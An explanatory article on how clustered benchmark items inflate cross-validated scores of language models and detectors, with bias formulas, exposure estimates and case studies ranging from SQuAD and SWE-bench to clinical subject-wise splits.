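# Grouped cross-validation for clustered benchmark items: how much shared sources inflate the reported generalisation of language models

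## What are clustered benchmark items, and where in language-model evaluation is anything cross-validated?

A benchmark is a collection of test items with known answers on which researchers score an AI system. The items often come in families, as when someone writes five questions about one document or changes the numbers in one arithmetic problem fifty times. These families matter when a developer uses part of the collection to build a system and the rest to test it, because a system trained on four questions about a document may have an advantage on the fifth that it will not have on an unfamiliar document. Grouped cross-validation keeps each family together when splitting the items, so that the score measures how well the system handles new documents.

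*SQuAD*, a reading-comprehension benchmark built from Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), gives a simple case of clustered items. Three of the questions on a passage about precipitation ask what causes precipitation to fall (gravity), which form it takes besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail (graupel), and where water droplets collide with ice crystals (within a cloud). If a developer trains a system on the first two questions and tests it on the third, the system has already processed the passage twice, along with two of its answer phrases. A correct third answer may owe something to that familiarity rather than to general reading skill. Rajpurkar and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning whole articles, 80% to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing. With about 200 questions per article, assigning questions individually would have put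 practically every article in both the training and test sets.

### Splits, folds and targets

A system learns from the *training set*. Its developers hold back the *test set* and score the system on it afterwards. If they split the data only once, the score depends heavily on chance. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, *k-fold cross-validation*. The analyst divides the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds, trains the system on all but one of them and tests it on the one left out. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the k scores.

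A *source* is the common origin of several items, such as a document, a question, a person, a template, an author, a code repository or a dataset. All items that share a source form a *cluster*, and any two of them are *sibling items*. A *random split* assigns items to training or test individually, ignoring their sources. A *grouped split* assigns whole clusters, so that no test item has a sibling in training. Grouped cross-validation is k-fold cross-validation that assigns whole clusters to folds. Its limiting case is leave-one-source-out, in which each source in turn is the test set.

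Whether a random or a grouped split is right depends on the *deployment target*, the cases the score is meant to represent. Hornung and colleagues recommend the random split if the finished system will be used on new items from sources in its training data. If it will be used on new sources, they recommend the grouped split, because a random split can then overstate performance. They consider this second case much more common when clusters are small. Repeating the wrong split does not correct the problem. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial written mostly for biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out that repeated random splits can give nearly the same score every time even though they all measure performance on subjects already seen in training.

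Much of the evidence on this bias comes from detectors, small systems that flag a language model's answer as false or a user's prompt as malicious. One common type is the *probe*, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The usual score for a detector is the *AUROC*, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

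The AUROC compares pairs of cases, which matters for clustered items because the two cases may come from different sources. A detector of hallucinations (fluent but false answers) can score well just by identifying the questions on which the model tends to fail. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) therefore also reports an AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5 on that measure, however high its ordinary AUROC.

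### How items come to share a source

The most familiar shared source is a passage, but in hallucination research it is more often a question, because researchers sample several answers to each question and label each answer as correct or not. Sharma and colleagues drew ten answers per question and kept all ten on the same side of the split. They note that the released code of an earlier detector, HARP, splits the data by answer. Synthetic documents can also share a source. In *SHELF* (2026), a bibliographic benchmark, several language models write a document to the same brief, which fixes the subject, genre, audience and length. In a pilot with 600 briefs and eight writing models, splitting the data by document put documents from 598 of the briefs on both sides.

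Translating a benchmark adds items but no new sources. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) contains the same 900 reading questions in 122 language variants. The questions are based on only 488 passages, so the items form nested clusters, with the versions of each question grouped within the set of questions on one passage. The benchmark is intended only for testing, but a developer who trained on its rows in one language and tested on those in another would be testing on the same passages in a new language.

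Items generated from the same template also form a cluster, because they share most of their wording. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school arithmetic problems from the test set of GSM8K, an older benchmark, turned the names and numbers into variables, and generated 50 versions of each problem. In safety evaluation, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) similarly tests AI tutors with "trap families", sets of items whose wording varies around a common core. It splits the items by family, with 18 families per subject domain for development and 42 for the test.

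Authors are easier to overlook because an item's text need not name its writer. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 paid writers, the most prolific of whom wrote 24% of the examples. They trained BERT, a small language model of the time, to guess the writer from the text alone. For the most prolific writer, it reached an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The items evidently retain their writers' habits of phrasing, and Geva and her colleagues recommend that no writer contribute to both training and test sets.

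At the largest scale, the source is a whole dataset. Developers of guard classifiers, which screen prompts for attacks on a language model, commonly pool examples from many published collections, each with its own style and mix of labels. In the pool that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines, one parent dataset, BIPIA, is 95.3% malicious. A classifier that recognised the BIPIA style could therefore label about 95% of its items correctly by marking them all malicious, without having learned to detect attacks.

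Some clusters have no identifier in the data file. *MemToC* (2026) tests how models handle conflicts between what they remember and what a tool returns. It includes sets of questions about one family or story, where the answer to one question is the subject of another. An automatic search placed 412 of the 605 questions in clusters of two or more, and two annotators had to settle 58 doubtful cases by hand.

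| Shared source | Data | Items | Sources | Average items per source | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | SQuAD | 107,785 | 536 | 201 | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| Question | Sampled answers to TriviaQA, one model | 99,600 | 9,960 | 10 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Question, translated | Belebele | 109,800 | 900 | 122 | *The Belebele Benchmark* |
| Template | GSM-Symbolic | 5,000 | 100 | 50 | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
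| Author | OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 65 | Geva and colleagues |

Averages like these hide how unevenly items can be spread across sources, and code repositories are the clearest example. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can fix real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Of its 2,294 problems, 850 come from the web framework Django and 386 from the algebra library SymPy, which together make up 54% of the benchmark. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025) also remark on this concentration in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*. Flask, the smallest contributor, supplies 11 problems.

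SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem subset that developers usually report, is even more lopsided. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), 231 of its problems come from Django, 75 from SymPy and one from Flask, so the first two repositories account for 61%. A model that improved by ten percentage points on Django and nowhere else would gain 4.6 points overall. The imbalance also makes it impossible to split the full benchmark by repository into five equal folds, because the fold with Django would hold at least 37% of the problems. Vergopoulos and colleagues responded by automating the construction of such benchmarks, and one of theirs, SWEE-Bench, has 885 problems from 366 repositories.

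### Fitted on the items, or only tested on them

Most headline scores of language models involve no cross-validation. The evaluator gives the items to a finished model and marks its answers. No model is trained on the benchmark, so there are no folds and no split to get wrong. Clustering still matters, but in different ways, and much confusion comes from applying a concern about one setting to another, so three situations need separate treatment.

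In the first, someone fits something on benchmark items and tests it on other items from the same benchmark. Cross-validation is mainly used here, and the bias from a random split applies directly. Examples include probes, guard classifiers, and language models fine-tuned (trained further) on part of a benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 problems from 37 repositories and fine-tuned their own model, SWE-Llama, on the roughly 10,000 that were short enough. None of the 37 repositories appears in the test set, so this is in effect a grouped split by repository. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, fine-tuned models on Django code and tested them on other Django code and on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of self-contained programming problems. Within Django, they kept each family of related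 classes (units of code that inherit behaviour from one another) on one side of the split, which left 3,180 training and 359 test examples. This split supports claims about unfamiliar parts of Django but not about unfamiliar projects, and they don't use it for the latter.

Fitting can happen without a training algorithm. The sycophancy benchmark's developers used their development families to calibrate and refine the scoring rubric, and a rubric adjusted by hand to certain items can fit their siblings better than it fits unrelated items. Worked examples in a prompt are a borderline case, because the model's parameters stay fixed but its answers can still draw on a sibling. Such examples don't always help: when Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to arithmetic problems, 2024 models still struggled even with several examples of the same question in the prompt.

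In the second situation, the evaluator only tests the model, but its developer has already trained it on sibling items. A model trained on an original GSM8K problem has been trained on a sibling of all 50 versions generated from that problem's template. The evaluator made no split, so re-dividing the benchmark changes nothing. Sources that the model was not trained on would help, as would a record of its training data.

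SWE-bench almost certainly falls under this heading, since its repositories are popular and public. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged that the models they tested had seen some version of the code, and compared older problems with newer ones to look for an effect. They were reassured that Claude 2, when given the files that needed editing, solved 4.87% of problems from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. Vergopoulos and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two new benchmarks, dividing the problems at each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. On the benchmark of popular applications, a coding agent running GPT-4o solved 12.2% of problems from before the cutoff and 7.2% of those after it. That was the only significant difference among six comparisons of model and benchmark, and six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about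 a quarter of the time.

Both comparisons also largely miss the help a model gets from knowing the project. Comparing problems by date can reveal that a model has seen particular ones, but a problem reported after the cutoff still comes from an older repository, and the model may have trained on hundreds of earlier problems from it.

One evaluation can combine these first two situations, and the split then controls for only one of them. SWE-Llama's fine-tuning data exclude the test repositories, but its base model, CodeLlama, had already been trained on code. *IRC-Bench* (2026) treats the two levels separately. The task is to recognise an unnamed person, place or other entity from someone's reminiscences. The benchmark keeps all the items about one entity in the same part of the data, so no test answer is also an answer in the fine-tuning data. Earlier exposure to a source inflates a score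 only if the score is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar sources. When a model is merely prompted, already knowing the entity therefore does not count as a leak, because the task measures that knowledge.

In the third situation the evaluator only tests the model, and the model had no siblings in its training data. Clustering then leaves the expected score alone. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the items tend to succeed and fail together. The precision is another matter, because ten questions on one passage carry less information than ten questions on ten passages. For clusters of roughly equal size, Baygin and colleagues give the approximation

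$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(\bar m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $\bar m$ the average number per cluster, $\rho$ the correlation between items of one cluster, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ the number of independent items that would give the same precision. Their example has 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, 20 from each. With a correlation of 0.6 the 600 segments are worth about 48 independent ones. A grouped split is no cure for this, since nothing was split. The evaluator needs wider error bars, and for those the same list of clusters is useful: *MemToC* uses its grouping once to assign folds and again to compute uncertainty by resampling whole clusters.

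"Expected score" here means the expected score on the benchmark's own mixture of sources, which for SWE-bench Verified is 46% Django. If a model had never seen any of the 12 repositories, its score would be an unbiased estimate of its success rate on that mixture, but could still be far from its success rate on a typical Python project.

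## When is ordinary cross-validation biased, and how large can the bias be?

Ordinary cross-validation, with its random splits, gives too high a score only if the cases in deployment will lack the siblings that test items usually have in training. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, give the general condition: cross-validation is unbiased when the held-out fold relates to the training folds as deployment cases will relate to the training set. In symbols, let $T$ be the training folds, $x$ the information the system receives about an item, and $y$ the correct answer. The condition is then

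$$P(y_{\text{held-out}} \mid x, T) = P(y_{\text{deployment}} \mid x, T)$$

In words, the training data must be exactly as informative about the held-out answers as about the answers in deployment.

Correlation within the data is therefore not enough to cause bias. Suppose a company trains a detector of false answers using questions about its 200 product manuals. If it will use the detector on further questions about the same manuals, the ordinary score is right and a grouped split would understate performance. The ordinary score is too high if the detector is meant for next year's manuals, even though the data are the same. Rabinowicz and Rosset think much of the literature misses this, and they object to the habit of prescribing leave-cluster-out or h-block methods (the latter keep a minimum distance between training and test locations) whenever data are correlated, whatever the purpose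 of the model.

Deployment can also fall between these two cases. Rabinowicz and Rosset consider small clusters nested in large ones, where a model is applied to new small clusters within the large ones it was trained on. For example, a coding model might be fine-tuned on one part of Django and used on another. Splitting its data by item leaves too much shared information between training and test, while splitting by repository removes too much. Ordinary cross-validation can also be too pessimistic, if the training items are unrelated to each other but the deployment cases will share sources with them.

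In deriving the condition, Rabinowicz and Rosset ignore the slight loss from training on K−1 folds instead of the full data. For the formulas below, they also assume that deployment items come from the same overall population as the existing ones, even if their sources are new. This assumption fails when a guard classifier meets a kind of attack absent from every source in its training pool. They leave such cases to further research.

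### The bias as a difference of covariances

When the condition fails, the size of the bias depends on how much the siblings help. For squared error this has a simple form. The expected error of a prediction $\hat y$ is

$$E(y-\hat y)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(y) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat y) + (E\,y - E\,\hat y)^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y, y)$$

Siblings in the training data lower the error through the last term, because they make the prediction move together with the correct value. Suppose that the predictions in deployment have the same mean and variance as those during cross-validation. The first three terms are then equal in the two settings, and subtracting the cross-validated error from the deployment error leaves

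$$\text{bias} = 2\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{CV}}(\hat y, y) - \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{deployment}}(\hat y, y)\right]$$

A positive value means that cross-validation underestimates the error. Rabinowicz and Rosset compute the covariances for given item features and then average over the features. They derive this form for linear predictors, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes.

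As an example of the formula, suppose each item has a numerical score, such as a difficulty rating, with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between siblings (the intraclass correlation) is 0.3, and unrelated items are uncorrelated. A system predicts a test item's score by averaging the scores of four training siblings and multiplying by the best factor, $4 \times 0.3/(1 + 3 \times 0.3) \approx 0.63$. This shrinks the average towards the overall mean because four items are a small sample.

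The average of four siblings has variance $(1 + 3 \times 0.3)/4 = 0.475$, so the prediction has variance $0.63^2 \times 0.475 \approx 0.19$. Its covariance with the test item's score is $0.63 \times 0.3$, also about 0.19. Under a random split the expected error is therefore

$$1 + 0.19 - 2 \times 0.19 = 0.81$$

On a new source, the system has no siblings to average. If it predicts the overall mean instead, its prediction is always 0 and the error is 1.00, the variance of the scores. If it uses the average of four items from an unrelated source, the error is $1 + 0.19 = 1.19$, because the prediction still varies but is unrelated to the item. Cross-validation therefore understates the error by 0.19 in the first case and 0.38 in the second.

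The covariance formula gives $2 \times (0.19 - 0) = 0.38$, which is the gap for the unrelated average. In that case the system forms its prediction as it did during cross-validation, so the variance of the prediction stays the same and only the covariance falls to zero. With the fallback, the variance of the prediction also falls to zero, which lowers the error by 0.19 and halves the gap. Rabinowicz and Rosset's full expression keeps the variance terms and gives the correct gap of 0.19 with the fallback.

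Either behaviour is possible in practice. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, describe the fallback as customary for statistical models with an explicit adjustment for each cluster, which the analyst sets to zero for a new cluster. A probe or a fine-tuned language model usually has no such adjustment. It may well treat an unfamiliar document like the most similar training document, which moves the error towards the higher figure.

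The same calculation for other intraclass correlations, again with four siblings and the best shrinkage factor, shows how quickly the gap grows:

| Intraclass correlation | Shrinkage factor | Error, random split | Error, new source, overall mean | Error, new source, unrelated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.51 |

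The gap between the random split and the fallback also grows with the number of training siblings. At a correlation of 0.3, the gap is 0.09 with one sibling and 0.19 with four. It approaches 0.30 as the number grows, because a perfectly known source mean explains 30% of the variance.

The bias can arise even when a system isn't designed to use siblings. Rabinowicz and Rosset show this for generalised least squares, a regression method that estimates only the general effects of the features, not the effects of individual clusters. Its coefficients still absorb some peculiarities of the training clusters, which improves predictions on held-out siblings. They fitted three such models to the Black Friday purchases of 100 retail customers and tested them on 900 others. Ordinary cross-validation understated the error, most of all for the model with the most variables, and did not select the best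 model, which used only the product category. In a second test, on Californian house prices, the largest model had the smallest bias of the three, so there is no general rule about which kind of model a random split will favour.

### Accuracy, other losses and neural networks

Few evaluations of language models use squared error. Yuval and Rosset show that the condition for unbiasedness holds for any loss function, meaning any rule for scoring a prediction against the truth. They also extend the formula for the bias to every loss that can take the form

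$$L(y,\hat y) = L_1(\hat y) - L_2(\hat y)\,y + L_3(y)$$

The terms $L_1$ and $L_3$ each involve only the prediction or only the truth, so they cancel in the comparison, and

$$\text{bias} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{CV}}(L_2(\hat y), y) - \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{deployment}}(L_2(\hat y), y)$$

For squared error, $L_2(\hat y) = 2\hat y$, which gives the earlier formula. With yes-or-no labels, every loss fits the pattern. For 0-1 loss, which counts a wrong label as 1 and a right one as 0, $L_2(\hat y) = 2\hat y - 1$, so the bias in the error rate is again twice the difference in covariance. Suppose half of all items are positive and a classifier marks half of them positive. If it is right 90% of the time in cross-validation and 80% of the time on new sources, the covariances are 0.20 and 0.15. Twice the difference is 0.10, which equals the ten-point drop in accuracy.

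The AUROC does not fit the pattern, because it is not an average over single items. Yuval and Rosset instead work out the bias in the true and false positive rates at each threshold, then rebuild the AUROC from the adjusted rates.

This analysis applies to any kind of predictive model, and Yuval and Rosset tested it on neural networks. One was an image network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Each training set had about 2,000 photographs of 100 people, and the test set had photographs of 900 other people. Over 200 such samples, ordinary tenfold cross-validation overestimated how well the network would do on new people, and an estimate of the covariance term accounted for most of the difference. Researchers can use such an estimate to correct the ordinary score instead of regrouping the data. In a simulation with logistic regression, the bias was large enough that ordinary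 cross-validation ranked three models in the reverse of their true order on new clusters, as measured by cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes.

### Exposure: how many test items have a sibling in training

For accuracy there is a more direct way to see where inflation comes from. Let $e$ be the exposure, the share of test items with at least one sibling in training. Let $a_1$ be the accuracy on items when they have a sibling in training and $a_0$ the accuracy on the same items when they have none. A random split mixes the two, while a grouped split gives only the second:

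$$A_{\text{random}} = e\,a_1 + (1-e)\,a_0, \qquad A_{\text{grouped}} = a_0$$

Subtracting gives

$$\text{inflation} = e\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

Exposure follows from the sizes of the clusters and the number of folds. Take a test item from a cluster of $m$ items, under K-fold cross-validation. Each of its $m-1$ siblings lands in the same fold with a probability of about $1/K$. The item is unexposed only if all of them do, so

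$$e \approx 1 - \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{m-1}$$

A random split exposes most items that have siblings, meaning that at least one sibling is in the training set. With five folds, the expected share of items exposed is 80% for pairs and $1 - 1/25$, or 96%, for clusters of three. A single split with 80% of the items in training gives the same figures. Using more folds raises exposure further, to 90% for pairs with ten folds.

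Real collections mix clusters with single items, so a collection's overall exposure is an average over all its items. In *MemToC*, a random five-fold split would expose between 80% and 100% of the 412 clustered questions, or 54% to 68% of the whole benchmark.

Inflation can be low even when exposure is high, because the second factor may be small. If a detector gets 85% right with a sibling in training and 75% without, clusters of three inflate its accuracy by 9.6 points. If siblings make no difference, inflation is zero even at full exposure. Exposure also doesn't measure how many siblings an item has. It barely rises beyond three or four items per cluster, but $a_1$ may keep rising as the system learns more about each source.

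The formula requires the same items in both conditions. Comparing the exposed and unexposed items of one random split does not give a valid estimate of $a_1 - a_0$, because the unexposed items are mostly those without siblings, which may be easier or harder for other reasons.

### From no bias to the largest possible

Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, inflation cannot exceed $e(1-a_0)$. Simulations and real data from other fields show what moves it within that range.

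Karim and Hossain (2026), in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, found biases at the lower end of the range. They simulated samples of 60 clusters with 60 people each, fitted a logistic regression on eight variables, and compared its cross-validated AUROC with its true AUROC on clusters outside the sample. They measured clustering by the intraclass correlation of the model's predictions. Ordinary cross-validation had practically no bias at a correlation of 0.10, but it overestimated the AUROC by 0.003 at 0.21, 0.011 at 0.39 and 0.024 at 0.62. The bias grew in the same way for other learners and was largest for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can fit more intricate patterns.

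They then examined three national health surveys, in which the correlation was only 0.02 to 0.04. Switching from random to grouped folds never changed the AUROC by more than 0.004. One survey, of American high-school students, had a design effect of 18.4, meaning that the sampling design multiplied the variance of an average by that factor, yet its AUROC changed by no more than 0.0005. Clustering can therefore require much wider error bars on a benchmark score without inflating the score.

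Karim and Hossain also simulated two cases in which ordinary cross-validation showed no appreciable bias. In one, the outcome was more common in some clusters than in others, but the variables did not reveal which cluster a person belonged to. In the other, the variables revealed the cluster, but the cluster had no effect of its own on the outcome. Bias therefore requires both that the model can detect something about an item's source and that this information helps it predict the answer.

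The simulations by Hornung and colleagues fit this account. When features varied freely within clusters, random folds understated the error only slightly with 10 clusters and not noticeably with 50. When one feature was constant within each cluster, as family income is within a household, the understatement was often considerable. Such a feature effectively identifies the cluster. Hornung and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found larger effects because their clusters were few and large, or because all items in a cluster had the same label.

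These simulations used five or eight numerical variables, so their small bias estimates may not carry over to text. A passage's names and vocabulary largely reveal which document it comes from, and a language model could often identify even the writer of a science question. The model can therefore nearly always recognise the source of a text, and the size of the bias depends mainly on whether knowing the source helps.

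Recognising an item's source helps a model most when all items from that source share one label. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) analyses this case for systems that identify drones by their radio signals. Researchers record a few flights, cut each recording into many short segments and split the segments at random. A classifier can then succeed by recognising the recording, since every segment comes from the same drone. Its accuracy under the random split approaches 1 however hard the real task is.

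Shulman simulated two types of drone, with eight recordings of each, on a task where the best achievable accuracy on a new recording was 0.65. He gradually strengthened a signature that was specific to each recording and unrelated to the type of drone. A random forest's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 1.00 under a random split, but fell from 0.62 to about 0.50, which is chance, under a grouped split. The final gap of 0.50 is larger than the 0.35 between perfect accuracy and the best achievable, because the forest learned the signatures instead of the weak real signal and so did worse on new recordings than it could have. A shortcut can therefore lower a model's accuracy on new data as well as inflate the estimate, and a random split reveals neither problem.

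On real recordings of two drone models, Shulman found that the F1 score, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.74 under a random split to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve, when he held out whole recordings. There were only four recordings of each model, so the exact figure deserves little weight. On a second task, detecting whether any drone was present, the AUROC fell only from 0.985 to 0.978. But the dataset had a single recording without a drone, and its segments had to stay on both sides of the split, so the small gap may only mean that the grouped split still leaked.

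Shulman's analysis also roughly indicates when memorising sources is possible. A linear classifier can fit any assignment of labels to recordings if the recordings are clearly distinct and there are no more of them than there are features. He had 16 recordings and 20 features. A probe on a language model often takes thousands of activations as input, so in principle it could memorise the labels of thousands of documents. Whether it does depends on how distinct the documents are in those activations and how strongly training discourages complicated solutions. Adding sources in the simulation reduced the problem only slowly, and the random split still gave 0.97 with 32 recordings of each kind.

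### Splitting by subject or by record

The best-known debate about this bias is in clinical machine learning, where the clusters are patients. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) called random splits record-wise and grouped splits subject-wise, and argued that a system for diagnosing new patients should be evaluated with subject-wise splits.

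Their illustration uses walking speed to diagnose Parkinson's disease. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed hardly separates the groups, so a subject-wise test gives roughly 50% accuracy. But if each person is measured ten times, a record-wise split almost certainly puts other measurements of the person being tested in the training data. The system learns from these that whoever walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and it scores 100%.

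Saeb and his colleagues found a similar effect in smartphone data from 30 people, where the task was to tell apart sitting, standing, lying down, walking, climbing stairs and descending them. With record-wise splits the error was about 2%, however many people the data included. With subject-wise splits it was 27% for two people and 9% for thirty, and it levelled off at around 7% with more folds. Part of that decline is real improvement from training on more people. All the participants performed every activity, so recognising a person did not reveal the activity. Other records from the same person presumably helped because people have their own ways of moving, and the system had already learned how that person climbs stairs. Record-wise splits can therefore bias the estimate even when a person's records have different labels, though a shared label makes the bias worse.

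They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction, 28 of which (45%) had split by record. Among the papers that reported an accuracy, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13.0% with subject-wise splits. The two sets of papers studied different problems, so the difference cannot be attributed to inflation alone.

Two reviewers of the paper, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, had doubts about parts of it or about how people would read it. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains their views and a reply from the original team. Little considers data produced by repeatedly picking a person at random and then a measurement of that person. Every measurement is then an independent draw from the same mixture distribution, even though the measurements cluster by person. A random split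 gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as the theory of cross-validation requires, but a subject-wise split does not, because the held-out person's measurements are distributed differently from everyone else's. Little supported this with data from Parkinson's patients. For the feature he plotted, each person's distribution differed significantly from that of the rest, while successive measurements of the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06.

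Little's argument is valid when future measurements will come from the people already in the dataset. Those measurements are further draws from the same mixture, so Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition holds for the random split. The condition fails for a new patient, who is a fresh draw from the population. Hundreds of measurements from each of thirty people are very different from a sample in which every measurement comes from a separately chosen person.

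The low correlation between successive measurements does not support the argument either, because a correlation computed within one person leaves out that person's average, which all of their measurements share. In the worked example above, the scores within a single source could vary randomly around their average. Successive items within that source would then be uncorrelated, but items from the same source would still have an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

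Varoquaux reaches much the same conclusion. For predictions about new people, he writes, the expected error must average over people, so all of a person's data belong on one side of the split. For predictions about known people, the expected error is conditional on who they are, so each person's data should appear on both sides. Saeb and his colleagues reply that a random split may be wrong even for known people. A system that forecasts the course of a disease must not learn from measurements taken after the one it is predicting, so the split must be chronological. They also argue that record-wise splits could make nose length appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease.

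Some of Little's points apply whatever the target. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a system can learn to detect age, and a subject-wise split will not reveal this because the held-out people show the same age difference. He also recommends running both kinds of split and treating an unexpected difference between their results as a warning that the system may be recognising individuals.

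A later study of survival after radiation in 24 minipigs, *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, similarly calls it best practice to report both record-wise and subject-wise results, on the grounds that record-wise splits overestimate performance and subject-wise splits underestimate it. This is a reasonable way to describe the uncertainty, but readers could wrongly take the midpoint as the best estimate. If the system is meant for new animals, its true performance may be far from the midpoint. The subject-wise models trained on 22 of the 24 animals, and the loss from leaving out two is probably small compared with the advantage of having trained on the animal being tested.

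## How is a grouped evaluation built?

An item often has several sources, and a developer can easily group by the wrong one. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) made this kind of mistake, then found and fixed it, in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* They built an agent, a language model that translates Oracle database code into code for PostgreSQL, another database system, using stored notes from its earlier translations. They wanted to know whether this memory improves its work on new tasks.

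Their data are 1,833 pairs, each made up of a snippet from Oracle's documentation and a reference answer. The reference answer is an example from PostgreSQL's documentation that an automatic search matched to the snippet, and nobody checked the matches by hand. It typically covers the same topic as the snippet but does not translate it. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's output resembles the reference answer, so it is only weak evidence that the code works. When they audited their split, they found that 264 of the 367 test pairs (72%) shared a reference answer with a training pair.

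### State the target and list the sources

A developer should start by writing down what will be new in deployment. Liu and Rue (2024) point out in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models* that "prediction" has no single meaning for dependent data until someone specifies where the next case will come from. In their example, students belong to classes, classes to schools and schools to regions. A model may have to predict the grade of a new student in a known class, in a new class or in a new school, and each task needs a different split. Baygin and colleagues note that once the developer has chosen the right unit to split by, even a single split into training and test sets can be sound, provided the test set is large enough and is not used during development.

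The next step is to list every source of every item, including sources of the answer. The migration team's automatic tests confirmed that no Oracle snippet or pair identifier appeared on both sides of the split. Their data file also recorded every pair as a one-to-one match. But the 1,833 pairs use only 664 different reference answers. Of these answers, 352 belong to only one pair each, while 28 belong to more than ten pairs each and together cover 517 pairs. The pairs also fall into documentation families, which are a third kind of source.

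Listing sources is easier when the developers generate the items themselves. Each trap family in the AI tutor benchmark from *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* starts from one misconception. The student states it with one of three levels of confidence, then presses the tutor to agree in one of three ways: using misplaced jargon, citing an authority, or asking not to be told they are wrong. This gives nine dialogues per family and 3,240 in all. The developers divided the 360 families, not the individual dialogues, between development and test. Because every dialogue has a known family, they could keep all nine dialogues from each family in the same set.

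Splitting by family still leaves one shared source. The student's words of pressure come from fixed lists of templates, so the same phrases can occur in development and test. This doesn't matter if the score is meant to describe new misconceptions under familiar forms of pressure. A claim about unfamiliar phrasing would also require a split by template.

### Choose the level to hold out

When sources are nested, the developer should hold out the highest level at which deployment cases will be new. If a model will meet new classes in known schools, the split should hold out whole classes and keep other classes from the same schools in training. Holding out whole schools would withhold information the model will have in deployment. It would also leave fewer clusters, which would make the score noisier.

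One documentation family can contain many reference answers, and one reference answer can serve several families, so the two groupings are not nested. A developer who wants both the reference answers and the families in the test to be new must split the data by both at once.

The developer links any two items that share a source of either kind. A *connected component* is a set of items joined by such links, directly or through a chain. Suppose items A and B share a reference answer, and items B and C share a documentation family. A and C share no source, but they must stay together because each must stay with B.

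Chains of this kind can join almost all items into one group. When Grynets and colleagues grouped by reference answer and family together, 1,754 of the 1,833 pairs (96%) fell into one component, which made a useful split impossible. Grouping by reference answer alone gave 664 components, the largest with 51 pairs. They chose the second grouping, although 88 of the 113 families in the new test set also occur in training. The new split therefore supports claims about new reference answers but not about new parts of the documentation.

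Another option is to discard data. A developer could hold out a fifth of the reference answers and a fifth of the families, test on pairs whose answer and family are both held out, and train on pairs with neither held out. If answers and families were unrelated, this would leave about 73 test pairs and 1,173 training pairs, and discard the other 587.

### Fill the folds

Each component then goes whole into one fold. Grynets and colleagues shuffled the components and assigned each in turn to whichever set was furthest below its intended share of 60% for training, 20% for validation or 20% for testing. This produced sets of 1,097, 362 and 374 pairs, almost the same sizes as before. But the number of different reference answers in the test set fell from 236 to 118, because all pairs that share a reference answer now go into the same set. A grouped test set can therefore contain much less independent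 information than a random one of the same size.

The folds should also have similar proportions of each label. Stratified grouped k-fold cross-validation aims for this while keeping each cluster in a single fold, although Baygin and colleagues warn that a perfect balance may not exist.

### Keep tuning inside the training folds

Every step that learns from data must use only the training folds. For a probe, these steps include choosing the layer, scaling the activations and setting the threshold for raising an alarm. For the migration agent, they include building the memory, which Grynets and colleagues froze before each test and never updated with test outputs.

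If the developer has settings to choose, *nested* cross-validation keeps the choice separate from the final score. The outer folds estimate performance. Within each outer training set, a second round of inner folds compares the candidate settings. Baygin and colleagues give the cost as

$$K_o\,(K_i\,C + 1)$$

fits, where $K_o$ is the number of outer folds, $K_i$ the number of inner folds and $C$ the number of candidates. Five outer folds, five inner folds and ten candidates require 255 fits. The extra work gains little if the developer has fixed all settings in advance and has a large, untouched test set.

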